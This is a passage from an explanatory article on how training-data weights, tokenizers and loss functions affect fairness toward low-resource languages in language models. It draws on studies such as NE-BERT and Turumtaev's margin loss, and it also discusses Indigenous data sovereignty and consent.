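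Helping the worst-served language requires the same comparison, and the answer can depend on the measure used. In Lacunza and colleagues' runs with equal weights on Salamandra-2b, Spanish had the worst perplexity of the six languages (12.19) and Basque the best (5.21). On IberoBench, Galician had the lowest score and Basque the next lowest. A rule that raised the weight of the worst-served language would therefore favour Spanish if it used perplexity and Galician if it used IberoBench scores.

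The moral case for favoring the worst-served languages is strong, since people with no usable system gain the most from getting one. In practice, though, one very difficult language can take up much of the training and improve little. DoReMi uses excess loss to try to avoid this, so that a source doesn't get more weight just because it is hard.

Blasi and colleagues surveyed the gaps across many kinds of language technology. They found speech synthesis results for more than 630 languages, all from one study, and for the vast majority the quality was about half that of the best English system. Question-answering tests covered at most 17 languages, and logical inference tests at most 15. These figures predate current models, which handle far more languages than the surveyed systems, but the incentives the researchers identified may have changed less. The economic output of a language's speakers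 predicted the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers did, and papers covering more languages earned no more citations than others.

### What the tokenizer takes away

A weight sets how many tokens of a language a model reads, but tokenizers built mostly on English split text in other languages into more tokens, so each token holds less text. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared the same 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. With the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 then used, Portuguese needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as English, Bulgarian 2.6 times, Burmese 11.7 times and Shan, a language of Myanmar, 15 times. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens, while the English word took one.

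Petrov and colleagues describe three consequences for users whose language is split into more tokens. The same request usually costs more, because most companies charge by the token. Processing takes longer, which could matter in an emergency service. These users can also give a model only much shorter documents, because it can read a limited number of tokens at once. Newer tokenizers have larger vocabularies and are trained on more text in other languages, so the 2023 figures no longer describe current models, but the consequences are the same wherever a gap remains.

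If a language takes more tokens to express the same content, a given training weight supplies less of that content. For example, when a sentence takes 2.2 times as many tokens as its English translation, a weight of 4% supplies only as much content as English would get from 1.8%. A minimum weight measured in tokens therefore protects some languages less than others.

The gap comes from the way most tokenizers build their vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Burmese or Shan character takes three, so those scripts need more merges to reach whole words, and their pairs are rare in a mostly English sample. *Equity with Efficiency*, the 2026 study of Southeast Asian languages, compared BPE with three alternatives:

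- Parity-aware BPE chooses the merge that most helps whichever language is currently worst off.
- MYTE gives short codes to morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, in each language.
- The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) has no fixed vocabulary and groups bytes according to how hard they are to predict.

The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each, using the same 100 million sentences in eleven languages. The second column gives tokens per sentence relative to English, averaged over the other ten languages, so 1 would mean no penalty. (For BLT, the tokens are groups of bytes.)

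| Tokenizer | Tokens per sentence, English = 1 | Gini coefficient | Training text (billion tokens) | Training time (hours) | Inference in several languages | Translation from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 1.73 | 0.220 | 72 | 68 | 40.56 | 13.39 |
| Parity-aware BPE | 1.24 | 0.028 | 82 | 87 | 40.43 | 11.36 |
| MYTE | 1.23 | 0.086 | 269 | 300 | 42.49 | 14.77 |
| BLT | 2.87 | 0.212 | 42 | 160 | 36.29 | 10.82 |

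Parity-aware BPE removed most of the inequality in token counts, and the study recommends it as the default. But compared with the model using ordinary BPE, the model using parity-aware BPE scored about the same on inference, worse on translation, and lower on a test of cause and effect (58.7 against 61.0). The MYTE model did best on inference and translation, but it took more than four times as long to train as the BPE model and scored 50.6 on a story-completion test where guessing would score 50.

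A likely reason for these weak results is that the team left the language weights almost as skewed as before. English made up 89.7% of the sentences, Burmese 0.03% and Lao 0.01% (about 10,000 sentences). A model cannot learn much Lao from so few sentences, whichever tokenizer it uses. The comparison suggests that a fair tokenizer without a reasonable weight helps as little as a reasonable weight with an unfair tokenizer, although the team did not test this by varying the weights.

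In the study's figures, languages with Indic-type scripts, such as Thai, Khmer and Tamil, need 2.18 times as many tokens as English under BPE. The study reports that their speakers pay 1.68 times as much as English speakers, but 1.68 is the ratio to languages written in the Latin alphabet, which need 1.30 times as many tokens as English.

### A hundredfold boost for a thousand sentences

Some developers see the tokenizer's vocabulary as a low-risk place to help small languages, because repeating text to train the tokenizer does not make the model train on the repeats. In *NE-BERT*, Nyalang (2026) built a model for nine languages of Northeast India. Two of them had almost no digital text, with 1,002 sentences in Pnar and 2,463 in Kokborok. To train the tokenizer, Nyalang counted each of these sentences 100 times and each sentence in three other small languages 20 times. Nyalang also cut Hindi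 to a twentieth of its real amount and English to a fifth. The model then trained on the real counts to avoid overfitting.

The boost was meant to give common Pnar and Kokborok words their own tokens. The next table compares the average number of tokens per word with that of three earlier models. Lower is better.

| Language | Boost | NE-BERT | IndicBERT-V2 | MuRIL | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
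| Pnar | 100 times | 1.61 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| Kokborok | 100 times | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.22 | 2.19 |
| Nyishi | 20 times | 1.67 | 2.34 | 2.44 | 2.36 |
| Meitei | none | 1.52 | 2.77 | 3.01 | 4.17 |

The languages with the largest boost gained the least. Meitei, with 1.35 million sentences and no boost, improved greatly. Counting a thousand sentences a hundred times makes the same words look more frequent but adds no new words, so the tokenizer still splits most words in other Pnar text. Nyalang did not build a tokenizer without the boost, so the boost may have helped a little more than the comparison with other models suggests.

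NE-BERT has a lower perplexity than mBERT on Pnar (2.92 against 5.30), but the models use different tokenizers, which makes such comparisons unreliable. Its advantage in part-of-speech tagging is more convincing. NE-BERT averaged 82.4% accuracy on Khasi, Mizo and Nagamese, against 73.3% for mBERT. However, none of these languages had the hundredfold boost, and the Khasi and Mizo test sets have only about 50 sentences each.

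### How the loss function pushes rare tokens aside

At each position in a text, the next-token loss raises the probability of the correct token and lowers the probability of every other token in the vocabulary. Training on an English sentence therefore also slightly lowers the probability of Burmese tokens. Turumtaev (2025), in *Stop Jostling*, calls this effect "marginalization" and argues that it harms rare tokens most.

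The model stores each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and it scores a candidate next token by how well its embedding matches the current context. When the candidate is correct, training moves its embedding towards the context. When another token is correct, training moves the candidate's embedding away from the context, in proportion to the probability the model gave the candidate. A common token's embedding gets plenty of moves in useful directions, while a rare token's gets few, along with many small pushes away from unrelated contexts.

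Turumtaev's remedy ignores any token whose probability is already far below that of the correct one:

ignore token i if P(i) < P(correct token) × e^(−margin)

With a margin of 2, training no longer lowers the probability of tokens that are less than 13.5% as likely as the correct one. A large margin results in the ordinary loss.

To test this, Turumtaev trained a very small model, with 800,000 parameters, to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. In a random 2% of the sentences, every character got a different code from the one it had in the rest of the text, as if the sentence came from another language with its own alphabet.

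| Training method | Accuracy, main language | Accuracy, simulated small language |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.9% | 31.5% |
| Ordinary loss, small language only | – | 28.5% |
| Margin of 1 | 53.0% | 37.1% |
| Margin of 0.6, with separate updates for each embedding | 52.7% | 48.7% |

The last version closed most of the gap without hurting the main language. It gave each embedding its own record in the optimiser, the program that applies the updates. Without separate records, the optimiser keeps moving a token's embedding after the pushes have stopped. The new loss also worsened perplexity at first, because the ignored tokens kept more probability than they should. In the last version, perplexity on the small language rose from 10.65 to 19.94, then fell to 6.17 after Turumtaev rescaled the model's probabilities.

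The 2% share equals the minimum weight that XDoGE gives each source, so a language at the minimum could still be affected. The simulation's small "language" has exactly the same grammar and spelling as the large one, which makes transfer between them unrealistically easy. But the two share no tokens, whereas Galician shares many with Spanish and Portuguese, which keeps those tokens from being rare. Turumtaev did not test real languages, but if the effect carries over to large models, it should be strongest for languages with their own script and very small for Galician.

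### Languages that are not on the list

A minimum weight protects only languages the developer has included. mT5 did not include Odia, an Indian language with 33 million native speakers, so Odia's representation ratio there is zero under any weighting rule. Blasi and colleagues report more than 6,500 languages worldwide, and even the broadest web corpus covers only about a third of them.

Guaranteeing some languages a minimum share of training text can harm the languages that have no such guarantee. Salamandra-2b had learned 35 European languages before Lacunza and colleagues gave it extra training on six, with a guaranteed share for each of the six and none for the other 29. IberianLLM-7B had also learned from text in Occitan, Aragonese and Balearic, but its further training left out all three. Models often lose some of their skill in languages that further training leaves out. Lacunza and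 colleagues did not report scores for the dropped languages, but they plan to look for ways to adapt such models with less harm to the other languages.

### Who decides whether a language is included?

Every definition of a fair share so far assumes that a community wants its language in the model. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data from and about them, question that assumption. They argue that a language belongs to the people who kept it alive, often while governments tried to suppress it, and that outsiders should not collect it without asking, even with good intentions.

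Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is the best-known example of a community controlling its own language data. It built its own speech recognition from Māori recordings gathered from volunteers, and refused to sell the recordings to outside companies. It shares data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which treats the community as caretaker of the data and requires uses to benefit Māori. Members of its team have criticised OpenAI for training Whisper, a speech recognition model, on Māori recordings from the web, and compare the collection of such data to the taking of land.

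The Global Indigenous Data Alliance generalised this position in its 2019 CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They respond to the open-data movement, which asks that data be easy to find and reuse but pays less attention to who gains. Under the CARE principles, giving a language a high weight in a commercial model could still be unfair if the company takes the profit and the community has no say.

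One reply is that withholding text harms speakers who would have liked to use the technology, because the leading models will handle their language badly or not at all, and younger speakers may turn to English. Te Hiku Media answers that communities can build their own tools. A small tool can be cheap to train; NE-BERT, for example, took 17 hours on one graphics processor and cost $7.31. But NE-BERT only analyses text, and no small community could afford to train a model that converses and writes as well as the leading ones.

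Another reply is that no single body can give consent for all speakers of a language like Galician, which has more than two million. Some authors may want their work in every model, and a collective veto would override them. This objection is weaker where a community has recognised institutions, as many Māori tribes do. In Spain, the regional languages have official status and their own public institutions, and a public research centre builds models for them, so voters have at least an indirect say.

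Open licences raise a similar problem. Wikipedia's volunteers have agreed to let anyone reuse their text, and Nyalang released the NE-BERT training text under a licence that allows commercial use with attribution. These licences record the permission of whoever published the text, but under the CARE principles that permission is not enough, because the person who publishes a traditional story may have no authority to give it away.

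A minimum weight makes consent more important because training repeats a small community's text more often. For Pnar, even a weight of 0.1% in a 100-billion-token run would mean more than 1,900 passes over Nyalang's 52,144 tokens. A model is more likely to memorise private material when training repeats it, and in a small community readers can often identify the people a text describes.

XDoGE's projection gives every listed source a weight of at least γ, so if a community refuses to have its text used for training, the developer can honour the refusal only by removing that source from the corpus.
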